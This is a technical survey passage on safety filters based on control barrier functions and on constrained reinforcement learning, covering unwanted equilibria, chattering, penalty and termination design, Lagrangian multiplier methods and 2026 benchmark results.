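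The term v²/4 makes this possible. With h = 10 − x alone, dh/dt would be −v, which does not contain the acceleration, so the filter would have nothing to adjust. *The Space-Time Transform* (2026) reports a simulation in which the action dropped out of the condition in the same way because the measurements first passed through a separate smoothing filter. No run stayed safe, and the plant went past the boundary by 176 m on average. *A Coupled Control Barrier Function Approach to Deadlock-Free Multi-Robot Conflict Resolution* (2026) also includes the stopping distance in its barrier function, plus a fixed distance.

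Few plants have such a simple formula. Borquez, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023) compute the function numerically in *On Safety and Liveness Filtering Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*. For each state, they find how close the plant will come to the forbidden region under the best possible control and the worst possible disturbances. For the cart without disturbances, this gives 10 − x − v²/4. Where the result is differentiable, it works as a barrier function for every γ ≥ 0. The method takes a lot of computation. A simulated blimp with four state variables needed a grid of 5.6 million points.

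If h is valid, a plant that starts in the safe set stays there whatever the nominal controller commands. This guarantee has three conditions:

- **The model is correct.** If the cart's brakes are worn, the filter can intervene too late.
- **The actuator is strong enough.** Some action within its range must pass the test in every safe state. The definition of a control barrier function does not by itself include the actuator's limits.
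- **The filter acts fast enough.** The proof assumes continuous correction. A filter that waits until h = 0 and samples every 0.1 s may notice the boundary 0.4 m late at 4 m/s, and the cart then hits the end stop at up to 1.3 m/s.

A moderate γ compensates for slow sampling. The filter lets the cart coast only while h is at least v/γ, and h falls by 0.1·v between samples. If γ is 10 per second or less, a coasting cart cannot cross the boundary between samples.

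### Coming to rest short of the goal

If the cart's target is 12 m, the filter brings it to rest at the end stop, which is the best possible outcome. But a filtered plant can also stop when a safe route to the goal exists. Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada (2020) proved in *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria* that this can happen when a quadratic program combines a barrier function with a control Lyapunov function, which measures the distance from the goal and should keep falling. It can happen even with a linear plant and one convex obstacle.

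For the plain filter, Mestres and colleagues give an exact condition. Suppose the goal lies inside the safe set and the nominal controller alone would bring the plant there from anywhere. Then the filtered plant rests at a point other than the goal if and only if

h = 0 and f + g·k = −c·g·gᵀ∇h for some c > 0.

The left side of the second equation is the motion under the nominal command. The right side points directly opposite the filter's correction, so the nominal motion and the correction cancel, and the point where this happens is called a boundary equilibrium.

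In one example, a robot moves in the plane and controls its velocity directly. Its goal is the origin, and its nominal command is −x, where x is now its position vector. A disc of radius 1 centred at (3, 0) blocks the way. A suitable barrier function is the robot's squared distance from (3, 0), minus 1.

At (4, 0), on the far side of the disc, the nominal command is (−4, 0) and ∇h is (2, 0). Since h = 0, the test requires the first component of the velocity to be at least zero. The nearest command that passes is (0, 0), so the robot stops 4 m from its goal. A memoryless controller then keeps sending the same command and having it refused, as in the third section, except that the filter refuses it instead of the motor drive.

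Changing γ does not help, because γ·h is zero on the boundary whatever γ is. Using another barrier function for the same disc, such as the plain distance from the edge, does not help either, because its gradient at (4, 0) points the same way. *Independence of Closed-Loop Equilibria and Stability* (2024) proves in general that the number and location of these equilibria do not depend on the choice of barrier function. They do depend on the safe set and the nominal controller, and also on the weighting if the quadratic program penalizes changes to some actuators more than others.

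### Why a nudge frees the robot from a disc

Whether a boundary equilibrium matters in practice depends on what happens next to it. Let θ be the robot's angle around the disc, with θ = 0 at (4, 0). On the edge, the filter removes the inward part of the nominal command and leaves the part along the edge, so the robot slides at

dθ/dt = 3·sin θ.

The rate is zero at θ = 0 and has the same sign as θ for small angles, so a robot at a small nonzero angle moves further away from (4, 0). The point is a saddle because it attracts the robot along the line through the disc's centre and repels it sideways. Only a robot that starts exactly on the x-axis beyond the disc gets stuck.

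If the robot is pushed 1 cm sideways along the edge, it slides around the disc and leaves it after 1.9 s, when the straight line to the goal no longer crosses the disc. After a push of 0.001 mm, it takes 5 s to leave. Sensor noise on real hardware is usually enough to free the robot, but in a noiseless simulation it can stay stuck forever.

A robot can also get stuck at the boundary when the controller commands acceleration. In an example from *Collision Avoidance for Convex Primitives via Differentiable Optimization* (2024), a round robot of radius 0.5 heads straight for a goal behind an ellipse and stops against the ellipse because the arrangement is perfectly symmetrical.

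A filter can do no better here than a single saddle point. Mestres and colleagues cite a theorem that, for a bounded obstacle in open space, no continuous controller can be safe and also reach the goal from every safe starting point.

### Obstacles that hold the robot

If the disc is stretched sideways into an ellipse, still 2 m thick but now 6 m wide, the robot again has a boundary equilibrium at (4, 0). A small sideways displacement now shrinks at a rate of 5/9 per second, because the wall is so flat that sliding along it carries the robot away from the goal and the nominal command pulls it back. Two saddles lie further along the wall, at about (3.4, 2.8) and (3.4, −2.8). A robot anywhere on the far side of the wall between them slides back to (4, 0).

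To escape, the robot would first have to move away from the goal, from 4 m to about 4.4 m. The filter never outputs such a move on the boundary, because the safe command nearest to "straight towards the goal" never leads away from the goal. Noise frees the robot only if it carries the robot 2.8 m sideways.

Mestres and colleagues prove that for a single bounded obstacle in the plane, if every boundary equilibrium is either a saddle or stable, there is one more saddle than there are stable points. Both cases fit this rule, since the disc has one saddle and no stable point, and the ellipse has two saddles and one stable point. If the safe region is bounded and connected instead, there are as many saddles as stable points.

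Their own examples show how varied the stable cases are:

- **A dented obstacle.** A peanut-shaped obstacle with its dent facing away from the goal traps a velocity-controlled robot in the dent.
- **A round safe region without obstacles.** The nominal controller reaches the goal by a detour that would leave the region. At (3, 3) its velocity is (9, 3), which points straight out of the circle, and the robot stops there although the direct line to the goal is free.
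- **A U-shaped obstacle.** For one plant with two state variables and a single input, the inside of the U contains a stable resting point under every linear nominal controller that would otherwise reach the goal.

In the second example, the nominal controller's path matters as much as its destination. Mestres and colleagues also prove that, with a circular obstacle and as many inputs as state variables, two nominal controllers with the same convergence rates can produce different sticking points behind the same filter, one stable and the other a saddle. An engineer therefore cannot distinguish the two controllers by checking only how quickly the unfiltered plant settles.

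The filter never intervenes, and so causes no trouble, when the nominal controller already keeps the state inside the safe set because its Lyapunov function decreases everywhere in that set.

Programs that include both a Lyapunov condition and a barrier condition can have unwanted resting points in the interior of the safe set as well as on its boundary. *On the Undesired Equilibria Induced by Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs* (2021) proposes a modified program that removes all the interior ones but only some of those on the boundary. With several obstacles, the constraints can conflict. *A Unified Stability Analysis of Safety-Critical Control using Multiple Control Barrier Functions* (2025) derives conditions under which the program still has a solution, and a geometric test to determine which resting points are stable.

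### Endless circling and escape to infinity

A filtered plant can also fail to reach its goal without ever stopping. Mestres and colleagues construct a limit cycle, a closed path that the plant repeats for ever, around a ball of radius 1 centred at (2, 0, 0). The nominal motion spirals towards the origin. The filter cancels the inward part of this motion, and the rest carries the plant around a circle on the ball's surface every 6.3 s. No choice of barrier function or α removes this path. In two dimensions, however, α(h) = γ·h with a large enough γ rules out limit cycles.

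A badly chosen limit can force the plant's state to grow without bound. Suppose a rule requires the cart's speed to be at least x − 1. A cart standing still at 0 m satisfies it. But a cart that starts at 2 m must move forward at 1 m/s or more, which takes it to positions where it must move faster still. This rule is artificial, but Mestres and colleagues prove that every linear plant with fewer inputs than state variables has some safe set with this property, whatever the controller. They also show that if the safe set's boundary is bounded, a large enough γ keeps the plant's path bounded.

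### Chattering at the boundary

The simplest filter, which Borquez and colleagues call least restrictive, passes every nominal command until the plant reaches the boundary and then applies the strongest safe action. Handing control to a backup controller follows the same pattern. The abrupt switch can cause chattering, in which the command alternates rapidly between two values.

Suppose a velocity-controlled trolley must stay below 10 m. The nominal command is 1 m/s forward, but the filter replaces it with 1 m/s backward whenever the position is 9.9 m or more. With samples every 0.1 s, once the trolley reaches 9.9 m it reverses at every sample, moving between 9.8 and 9.9 m. The limit holds, but *The Space-Time Transform* notes that such switching can cause gearbox fatigue, heat and structural resonance on real robots.

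Hysteresis slows the switching by using two thresholds, and the gap between them indirectly sets the switching rate. If the filter takes over at 9.9 m and releases control only at 9.5 m, the trolley reverses every 0.4 s instead of every 0.1 s, but it moves back and forth across 40 cm and spends more time away from the limit. *Safety Control Synthesis with Input Limits* (Thomas, He and Sentis, 2018) used this scheme on a simulated inverted pendulum. When the pendulum's target lay beyond the position limit, rapid switching held the pendulum very close to the limit, and it resumed tracking once the target came back into range.

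Smooth blending, as in the barrier condition, limits the command before the plant reaches the boundary. With γ = 1, the trolley's speed can be at most 10 − x, so it travels at full speed until 9 m, then slows steadily and settles at 10 m without reversing.

Borquez and colleagues compared the approaches on the simulated blimp and a small wheeled robot. Their third filter also intervened only at the boundary, but it applied the nearest safe command instead of the strongest one.

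| Filter | Command at the boundary | Simulated blimp | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least restrictive | Strongest safe action | Jerky; slightly entered obstacles | Lowest of the three |
| Nearest safe command at the boundary | Closest to nominal | Smoother; slightly entered obstacles | Optimisation only at the boundary |
| Smooth blending | Closest to nominal, restricted earlier | Kept clear of obstacles | Optimisation at every step |

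The first two filters entered the obstacles because the time step and the grid were finite. On the wheeled robot, Borquez and colleagues prevented collisions by making these filters switch slightly before the boundary. They recommend blending with a large γ. A small γ made the blimp take a long, curving route and increased control effort and jerk on the wheeled robot.

Blending can still chatter if sampling is too slow. Near the end stop, h and v are both very small, and the cart's bound, −2 + 2γh/v, depends on their ratio. With γ = 1, samples every 0.1 s and a nominal controller that keeps pushing forward, once the cart is within about 10 cm of the end stop, the command starts to alternate between speeding up and braking.

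Other designs smooth the transition. *Safety Control of Uncertain MIMO Systems Using Dynamic Output Feedback Barrier Pairs* (2023) replaces the switch with an S-shaped curve when the gap between the thresholds is small, and *Perception-Limited Smooth Safety Filtering* (2025) uses a smooth weighting between the nominal and safe modes. *Advanced safety filter based on SOS Control Barrier and Lyapunov Functions* (2024) leaves the existing controller unchanged in a normal operating region and designs the constraints outside that region so that the command changes continuously. *An Error-Based Safety Buffer for Safe Adaptive Control* (2025) found that one of its two designs chattered as the plant neared the boundary, even though it used a hand-tuned, smoothed form of hysteresis. The other design avoided the chatter by applying the filter to a reference model that the plant follows.

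Smoothing that adds delay can make a controller less safe. In one version of the method in *The Space-Time Transform*, lag in a smoothing filter delayed full braking, and the plant crossed the boundary in 8% of runs.

### Getting the plant moving again

Because the filter accounts for only the present step, the most general remedy is a planner that finds a route around the obstacle. For the wide ellipse, one waypoint at (3, 4) is enough. The robot slides along the ellipse, passes its end and then has a clear line to the origin. The planner needs a map and computing time, but the filter still protects the robot if the map is slightly wrong. *Exact Signed-Distance Control Barrier Functions via Minkowski Operations for Safe Navigation* (2026) calls deadlocks "inevitable" in its combination of barrier and Lyapunov conditions, and treats the filter as a complement to a global planner. Modelling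 the exact shapes of the robot and obstacle also revealed a new type of deadlock involving the robot's rotation.

A designer can also change the nominal controller. If the robot at the ellipse corrects its sideways position with a gain of 0.3 instead of 1, the stable point at (4, 0) becomes a saddle and the other two equilibria disappear. But the robot leaves the saddle slowly, since a 1 cm displacement takes about half a minute to grow to 1 m. The new gain also suits only this obstacle in this orientation, and no linear gain works for the U-shaped obstacle.

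*FORMULA* (2026), a method for robots moving in formation, changes the nominal controller's reference only when it detects a deadlock, meaning that safety penalties dominate and a robot is barely moving. It then shifts that robot's reference position until the conflict eases. This leaves the low-level command and the safety constraint unchanged, but the robot has to stall before the method reacts.

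Gonçalves, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2023), in *Using Circulation to Mitigate Spurious Equilibria in Control Barrier Function*, add a second constraint that makes the robot move around any nearby obstacle:

T·u ≥ β(D).

Here T is a direction along the obstacle's surface, D is the distance from it, and β is positive close to the obstacle and negative far away. If β is 0.5 at the surface, a robot at (4, 0) must move along the edge at 0.5 m/s or more, so it can't stop there. Gonçalves and colleagues prove that the program always has a solution and that its command changes continuously. Resting points other than the goal can exist only where β = 0 and the nominal command points exactly opposite to T.

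In simulation, a four-joint arm got stuck below a circular obstacle without the circulation constraint but reached its target with it. The same was true of five drones among trees and a wall.

The designer has to choose the direction of circulation in advance, so the robot may take the longer way round. The theory also assumes direct control of velocity and an even number of position variables. In three dimensions, the hairy ball theorem shows that no continuous rule can assign a non-zero sideways direction to every point on a ball's surface. The drones had 15 position variables, so Gonçalves and colleagues used a workaround that the proofs do not cover. *Collision Avoidance for Convex Primitives via Differentiable Optimization* proposes a circulation mechanism for systems controlled through acceleration.

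When several robots filter their commands against one another, they can deadlock, each waiting for the others to move. Sinhmar, Srivastava and Leonard (2026) observe in *Neuromorphic Decision Dynamics for Deadlock-free Safe Navigation in Congested Environments* that such deadlocks remain stable when every robot follows a purely local rule. In their design, each robot speeds up or slows down along its own path depending on which robot is likely to arrive first. As a conflict becomes urgent, feedback between the robots' movements amplifies tiny differences in arrival time until an order of passage emerges. They prove that no deadlock occurs under stated conditions on sensing range, gains and actuators, although robots that meet head-on still need a new path.

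### When the nominal controller is a neural network

The safety guarantee holds whichever controller proposes the action, because the barrier condition restricts the action that reaches the plant. Commercial software already offers this kind of filter. In MathWorks' *Train Reinforcement Learning Agent with Constraint Enforcement*, the filter replaces a network's command with the nearest one that satisfies the constraints. The example requires a ball to stay between 0 and 1, and the filter is set to keep it between 0.1 and 0.9 to leave a margin. A second network predicts how the ball responds, so the protection depends on that network's accuracy.

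The condition for a boundary equilibrium also applies to any frozen policy that computes its action from the state alone. The plant stops wherever the network's command directly opposes the filter's correction, and using a different barrier function for the same safe set will not get it moving again. A policy that keeps some randomness will drift off a saddle point, as the nudged robot does, but small noise will not get it past a wide wall.

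The results about the plant's overall behaviour are harder to apply to learned controllers. The counting rule and the exclusion of limit cycles in the plane assume that the nominal controller reaches the goal from every starting point without a filter, and that its command changes at a bounded rate as the state changes. Common networks meet the second assumption, but engineers can rarely prove the first. A network may have resting points inside the safe set, where the filter does nothing. Training with the filter in the loop can change where the filter corrects the policy, but it doesn't change the condition for getting stuck.

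For a velocity-controlled robot in the plane, an engineer can look for sticking points by evaluating the network around the obstacle's edge. The robot will stop wherever the command points into the obstacle and its component along the edge changes sign. Such a point is a trap if the commands on both sides lead towards it, and a saddle if they lead away. A six-joint arm's boundary has too many dimensions to cover this way, so a search can find traps but cannot rule them out.

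## Teaching state limits through reward, cost budgets and termination

A policy that runs without a filter stays within its state limits only if it has learned to do so in training. An MPC optimiser is given the limits as constraints, but a learning agent has to learn them from the numerical feedback it gets after each step. The designer can build the limits into that feedback by subtracting a penalty from the reward, cutting off later rewards, or counting violations separately and capping their expected total.

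### Penalties set an exchange rate

With a penalty, the agent maximises the total of r − w·c, where r is the task reward, c measures the violation at each step and w is a weight the designer chooses to set how much reward each unit of violation cancels. Suppose an oven controller earns 1 point per tray and loses w points for each minute above 400 °F, and every minute of overheating lets it finish two extra trays. Each minute of overheating then gains it 2 − w points, so it overheats whenever it can if w is below 2 and never if w is above 2. A designer who would accept ten minutes of overheating a day cannot set that limit by adjusting w.

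Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, give a small mathematical example of the same jump. The task is to choose an angle x between 0° and 90° to make cos x as small as possible while keeping sin x at or below a limit. For a limit of 0.5, the answer is 30°. If a penalty w·sin x replaces the limit, the best angle is 90° for every w below 1, which breaks the limit, and 0° for every w above 1, which gives the worst possible score. For convex problems a suitable weight exists, but the designer has to find it by trial and error. In one case that Ramirez and colleagues describe, where at least half of a network's parameters had to be zero, the search took seven full training runs.

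A weight that suits one task can be wrong for another. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of simulated robots, tested a method that subtracts the cost from the reward with a weight of 1 on every task. The benchmark allows an average cost of 25 per run. When a robot had to push a block past hazards, the average cost was 151. When a humanoid had to run below a speed limit, the average cost was only 1, and it earned less reward than a humanoid trained by a method that used more of the allowance (2,221 against 2,443).

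A larger penalty can also stop the agent from doing the task, as penalties for invalid actions did in the simulated computer network. Another method in the benchmark, PPOSauté, shows the agent how much of its cost allowance remains and penalizes it once the allowance is gone. Tomilin and colleagues varied the penalty on a navigation task, with three training runs per setting:

| Penalty | Reward | Cost (25 allowed) |
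|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34.6 | 93.6 |
| 5 | 20.1 | 92.8 |
| 20 | −11.2 | 12.2 |

Only the largest penalty kept the agent within its allowance, but the agent then reached its goals too rarely to earn a positive reward.

### How large a penalty is enough

In theory, a large enough penalty can enforce a limit that the plant must never cross. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) proves that for any penalty above some finite threshold, every optimal controller avoids failure wherever failure is avoidable and collects as much reward as any safe controller can.

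The proof assumes that a plant in a doomed state, from which no action can save it, fails within T steps. If a failure ends the run and all task rewards lie between 0 and 1, the formula of Massiani and colleagues implies that any penalty above

(G + 1/γ) / γᵀ, with G = 1 + γ + … + γᵀ,

is sufficient. G is the most that the agent can collect on its way to failure. Dividing by γᵀ makes up for the discount on a penalty that arrives T steps late.

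| Steps until failure, T | Sufficient penalty, γ = 0.99 | Sufficient penalty, γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 25 | 82 |
| 100 | 177 | about 420,000 |

The first row fits the cart, which can brake for up to 20 samples from 4 m/s before it hits the end stop. The second row would suit a heavier plant with weaker brakes. A short-sighted agent controlling that plant needs a very large penalty, because the crash comes so long after the decision that caused it.

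The theorem describes the optimal controller, which training may not find. Massiani and colleagues warn that an arbitrarily large penalty can lead to poor exploration and numerical trouble, so the smallest sufficient penalty is preferable. The result also fails once the designer tolerates some risk. In their counterexample, a risky action earns more reward, and the risk budget allows the agent to choose it 10% of the time. The best policy always takes the risk if the penalty is below 10 and never does if it is above 10. At exactly 10, every probability of taking the risk earns the same, so the agent has no incentive to choose 10%.

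### Ending the run

When the simulator ends a run at the limit, the agent loses all the rewards it would still have earned. With a reward of 1 per step and γ = 0.99, an endless run is worth 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100. A shortcut with a 1% risk of ending the run therefore loses the agent about 1 point on average, and an agent that maximises its expected total takes the shortcut if it gains more than 1 point. To deter a shortcut that gains 5 points, the designer would have to add a crash penalty of about 400, so that a crash loses the agent 500 points in total and a 1% risk of it cancels the gain. With γ = 0.9, an endless run is worth only 10, and a gain of 0.1 is enough to justify the same risk.

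Termination therefore acts as a penalty whose size depends on the state. An agent loses more when it expects a long, rewarding run than when it is stuck or nearly out of time.

Ending the run also changes the training data. *DeepMimic* (2018), which trained simulated characters to imitate recorded movements, ended each run when the character fell. Otherwise the early data would have consisted mostly of characters struggling on the ground. *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP* (2021) ends the run at any violation, on the grounds that an ideal policy never breaks a limit and so doesn't need to learn what to do afterwards. A real plant can still cross a limit after a push or a sensor error, and the policy then has to act in states left out of its training.

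### When crossing the limit pays

If the rewards are negative, ending the run saves the agent from further losses. Suppose the cart starts at rest at 0 m and loses 1 point per sample until it comes to rest at 9.7 m. The fastest proper trip takes 4.4 s, so the cart loses 44 points. If the cart accelerates all the way, it hits the end stop after 3.2 s, which ends the run with a loss of only 32 points. Crashing is therefore the best policy unless the designer adds a crash penalty of more than 12 points.

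*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) proves a general version for an idealised agent that knows its environment exactly. The agent chooses certain termination whenever it is available if all rewards are negative, and avoids it if rewards are never negative. *DERAIL* (2020) uses this effect to test learning algorithms. The agent can either move back and forth between two states until time runs out or enter a third state that ends the run. Every reward is +1 in one version of the test and −1 in the other. An algorithm with a built-in bias towards ending runs does well when rewards are −1 and badly when they are +1.

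The sign of the reward matters even when the agent learns its reward function from demonstrations. In *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020), agents with only positive rewards ran until the time limit every time without completing the task. Negative rewards worked well where completing the task was the only way to end a run. In a task with several possible endings, they led to shorter runs but fewer successes. Adding a constant to make every reward positive therefore removes the incentive to crash, but it can encourage the agent to delay finishing the task.

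### Termination in proportion to the violation

Ending the run at every violation can also prevent learning. In *CaT*, Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024) trained a four-legged robot under more than 60 limits on torque, speed, contact force and posture. When any violation ended the run immediately, the agent earned no reward. An untrained robot always violates some limit, so the agent probably never received a signal about which violations were worse.

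Their alternative, constraints as terminations (CaT), ends the flow of rewards with a probability δ that grows with the violation:

δ = max over all limits i of p_i · min(c_i / c_i,max, 1).

Here c_i is the amount by which the robot exceeds limit i, and c_i,max is a running average of the largest recent excess. The designer chooses p_i, the highest termination probability for that limit. The simulation continues, but the algorithm multiplies the current reward and all later ones by 1 − δ, which on average has the same effect as ending the rewards at random.

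Suppose p_i = 0.25 and the robot exceeds the limit by half of the largest recent excess, c_i,max, so δ = 0.125. With a reward of 1 per step and γ = 0.99, one such step lowers the discounted return from 100 to 87.5. Repeating the violation at every step lowers it to 6.5. But if the excess is just 1% of c_i,max, δ is 0.0025, and the return is still 80 when the robot violates the limit at every step. Violating the limit then gives a higher return than obeying it if it raises the reward per step by more than a quarter. As the violations shrink during training, c_i,max shrinks too, so the same small excess is penalized more heavily.

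Chane-Sane and colleagues set p_i to 1 for collisions and foot impacts, and raised it from 0.05 to 0.25 during training for the other limits. On flat ground in simulation, averaged over four training runs, CaT exceeded the torque limit 0.5% of the time. Their version of P3O, a method that adds a penalty for exceeding a cost budget, exceeded the torque limit 8% of the time and earned less reward. On the real robot, CaT policies crossed stairs, a slope and a high platform in 79% of attempts and exceeded the torque limit 0.5% of the time. They often did not attempt the stairs sideways. A version of CaT that also expressed the walking task as a constraint succeeded in 91% of attempts, but exceeded the torque limit 1.7% of the time.

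In *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations*, Belmonte-Baeza, Cazorla and colleagues (2026) applied CaT to a simulated four-legged robot with an arm. The trained policy spent less time violating soft limits than a policy trained without limits, by up to a factor of ten, and it never broke a hard limit. They say the remaining soft violations are expected with this method. Because δ depends only on the worst violation, breaking three limits at once raises δ no more than breaking the worst one alone.

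Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues also found that CaT interferes with negative reward terms. If a step carries a penalty of 2 for wasted power and δ is 0.5, the penalty shrinks to 1 exactly when the robot is violating a limit. They therefore rewrote all such terms as positive rewards for good behaviour.

The probability of termination can also depend on the history of a run. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator* (2022), an outside observer, such as a human operator, becomes more likely to stop the agent as costs accumulate, and the agent has to infer those costs from the stops alone.

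### A budget for expected cost

A constrained Markov decision process keeps violations out of the reward. Each step produces a reward r and a separate cost c, for instance 1 whenever the plant is over its limit. The agent has to

maximise E[Σ γᵗ·r_t] subject to E[Σ γᵗ·c_t] ≤ d,

where E is the average over many runs and d is the budget. The designer now states the permitted amount of violation instead of guessing the weight that would lead to it. Ramirez and colleagues argue that this also makes safety decisions visible. Raising d openly relaxes the requirement, while lowering a penalty weight relaxes it just as much and can pass for routine tuning.

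Most algorithms solve the problem through its Lagrangian,

L = J_r − λ·(J_c − d),

where J_r and J_c are the expected totals of reward and cost. The multiplier λ acts as a penalty weight that the algorithm adjusts itself. One round of training has three steps:

1. The agent runs its current policy, and the algorithm estimates the average cost J_c.
2. The algorithm sets λ to max(0, λ + η·(J_c − d)), where η is a step size.
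3. The algorithm improves the policy as if the reward were r − λ·c.

With a budget of 25, an average cost of 65 and η = 0.01, the second step raises λ by 0.4. λ rises while the policy is over budget and falls while it is under. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes λ as a learned price of violation. According to *CSPO* (2026), some versions also divide the combined objective by 1 + λ, so that a high λ does not make the policy updates too large.

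### Why the multiplier oscillates

In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) recognised that the multiplier update is integral control. The error is J_c − d, and the multiplier λ is its running sum. Like the oven's integral in the second section, λ peaks when the error falls to zero, so the cost keeps falling well below the budget. λ then drops too far, and the violations return.

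In a simplified example, the cost changes by 5·(1 − λ) per round, so it holds steady at λ = 1. Training starts at λ = 1 with a cost J_c of 35, a budget d of 25 and η = 0.05. Stooke and colleagues' remedy is to compute λ with a full PID controller. The last column shows the result of adding only the proportional term, 0.1·(J_c − d).

| Round | Cost, integral term only | Cost, with proportional term |
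|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35 | 35 |
| 3 | 23 | 21 |
| 6 | 15 | 23 |
| 9 | 26 | 25 |
| 12 | 35 | 25 |

The proportional term lowers the Lagrange multiplier as soon as the cost falls, which damps the oscillation. A derivative term reacts to how quickly the cost is changing and can raise the multiplier before the cost exceeds the budget. Even in Ramirez and colleagues' one-variable example, the Lagrangian method found the correct angle only with a strongly damped proportional–integral update.

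Making the multiplier respond perfectly would not help. For a fixed policy, L is linear in λ, so the λ that enforces the budget most strongly is either zero or the largest allowed value. Optimal actions without a cost are bang-bang for the same reason. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu et al., 2026) changes the objective so that the exact response no longer jumps between the extremes.

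The PID version has gains to tune, and studies disagree about how much they matter. Tomilin and colleagues found that the final cost stayed close to the budget for most values of the proportional and integral gains, but they did not vary the derivative gain. In *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026), lowering the derivative gain from 1 to 0.001 raised the average cost from 35 to 121 when a simulated car had to push an object. On a second task, a gain of 1 gave the worst result of the three values tested. Tuning is harder with several simultaneous limits, and *LOCU* (2026) found stable tracking of the budgets only within a narrow range of gains.

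### Constrained policy optimisation

Constrained policy optimisation (CPO; Achiam et al., 2017) applies the cost budget as a constraint on each update instead of adjusting a penalty weight over many rounds. It estimates how a small change in the policy's parameters would affect expected reward and cost, then chooses the change that raises reward most while keeping the estimated cost within the budget. The change must also stay inside a trust region, a bound on how far one update may move the policy, because the estimates are reliable only near the current policy. If no change in that region meets the budget, CPO ignores reward and takes a step to reduce the cost.

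The estimates come from a limited number of runs, so the real cost can exceed the budget after an update that looked safe. In *GUARD* (2023), an earlier benchmark, Lagrangian methods were generally the safest. CPO and related methods achieved higher rewards but did not reliably stay safe on robots with many joints.

### What a budget allows in a single run

As the oven in the first section showed, a budget limits only the average, so a policy can meet it even if a few runs are very costly. *Saute RL* (2022) recorded the costs of individual runs during training on a driving task:

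| Method | Mean cost | 90% of runs at or below | 99% of runs at or below |
|---|---|---|---|
| PID Lagrangian | 13.7 | 48 | 83 |
| CPO | 16.8 | 53 | 73 |
| Lagrangian on the worst runs' average cost | 1.0 | 0 | 39 |
| Sauté | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

With the PID Lagrangian, about one run in ten had a total cost at least three and a half times the mean. Sauté, which shows the agent its remaining budget, did far better because it applies the budget to each run separately. But this advantage depends on its settings. In newer tests by Tomilin and colleagues, their version of Sauté exceeded the budget on three quarters of the tasks. One parameter, which sets how the remaining budget changes over time, largely determined whether the agent ignored the limit or became so cautious that it earned little reward.

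A chance constraint limits the probability of a violation instead of its average amount. *Ranking-Augmented On-Policy Optimization with Adaptive Advantage-Normalization for Constrained Control* (2026) writes one for a quantity such as a battery's charge, which has to end the run within a set band with at least a chosen probability. A state-wise constraint applies to every state the plant visits, so good behaviour at one moment cannot offset a violation at another. Three patterns of behaviour over 100 runs show how the requirements differ:

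| Steps over the limit in 100 runs | Average of at most 1 per run | At most 5% of runs violate | No step violates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in every run | Met | Broken | Broken |
| 100 in one run, none in the others | Met | Met | Broken |
| 1,000 in one run, none in the others | Broken | Met | Broken |

The chance constraint in the table does not account for how long or how badly a run violates the limit, so it is a poor fit for cumulative damage, such as that from overheating. It fits collisions better, because the first collision is what matters.

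State-wise limits are the hardest to learn. *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints* (2023), a study of legged robots, notes that a policy with random actions can hardly keep the probability of a violation at exactly zero. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a network to compute a separate multiplier for each state. Such networks can assign high multipliers to safe states near a hazard, and their multipliers oscillate as a single one does. CaT also checks every step. *Phase-Gated Constrained Reinforcement Learning for End-to-End Capture and Detumbling of Non-Cooperative Targets* (2026) uses CaT for a spacecraft, partly because it penalizes a hard impact as soon as it happens. But CaT only discourages violations, so it does not guarantee that a state-wise constraint holds.

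### Benchmark results in 2026

For several years, most comparisons used Safety Gym, which OpenAI released in 2019, and its 2023 successor, Safety-Gymnasium. Tomilin and colleagues built CRAX to run on graphics processors, which made training up to 200 times faster and let them repeat each experiment more often. They trained seven safe-learning methods and ordinary PPO on eight tasks at three difficulty levels, with ten training runs each. A method counted as safe on a task if its average cost over the final test runs was below 25. The last column gives the number of tasks on which a method earned the highest reward among the safe methods.

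| Method | Treatment of costs | Safe, of 24 | Best, of 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Ignores them | 3 | 2 |
| PPOCost | Fixed penalty | 12 | 1 |
| PPOLag | Lagrange multiplier | 23 | 2 |
| PPOPID | PID multiplier | 19 | 1 |
| PPOSauté | Allowance shown to the agent | 6 | 1 |
| P3O | Penalty weight that grows during violations | 17 | 8 |
| FOCOPS | Trust region, related to CPO | 20 | 6 |
| CRPO | Alternates between raising reward and cutting cost | 14 | 3 |

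The safety column exaggerates some differences. PPOPID missed the threshold of 25 on five tasks, with costs between 25.2 and 26.5. The fixed penalty missed by much more, with a cost of 418 on the hardest pushing task. Both multiplier methods often finished just under 25, because more violation usually brings more reward. Such a policy has no margin, like an MPC plan that runs along a limit.

A method can also meet a safety limit by doing almost none of the task. On the hardest version of a task in which a six-legged robot had to walk with some feet off the ground, all five methods that met the budget earned a reward of 0.1 or less. FOCOPS met the humanoid's speed limit but earned a reward of 228, less than a tenth of PPOLag's.

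The ranking by reward is fragile. Lowering the general PPO setting that limits the size of each update raised PPOLag's reward on the pushing task from 25 to 81, which put it ahead of FOCOPS. The number of training runs also matters. Averaged over the tasks, the margin of error was about 40% of the mean with three runs and 22% with five. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) reports that in tasks with several rooms, most existing methods achieved either high reward or low cost, and only its method achieved both. That method was tuned, but most of the others were run on default settings, so tuning may explain part of the difference.

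Final scores also don't show whether a method exceeded its budget during training. In the humanoid speed task, all the constrained methods that Tomilin and colleagues tracked met the budget by the end, but all except FOCOPS exceeded it earlier in training. PPOPID violated the budget less than PPOLag on every task where either method violated it, as it was designed to do.

Stricter budgets are becoming more common. *SGPC* (2026) tests its method on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks with budgets of 25, 15 and 5. Tomilin and colleagues found that PPOLag adapts to a tighter budget, but that reducing the budget by 10 lowers reward much more than increasing it by 10 raises reward.

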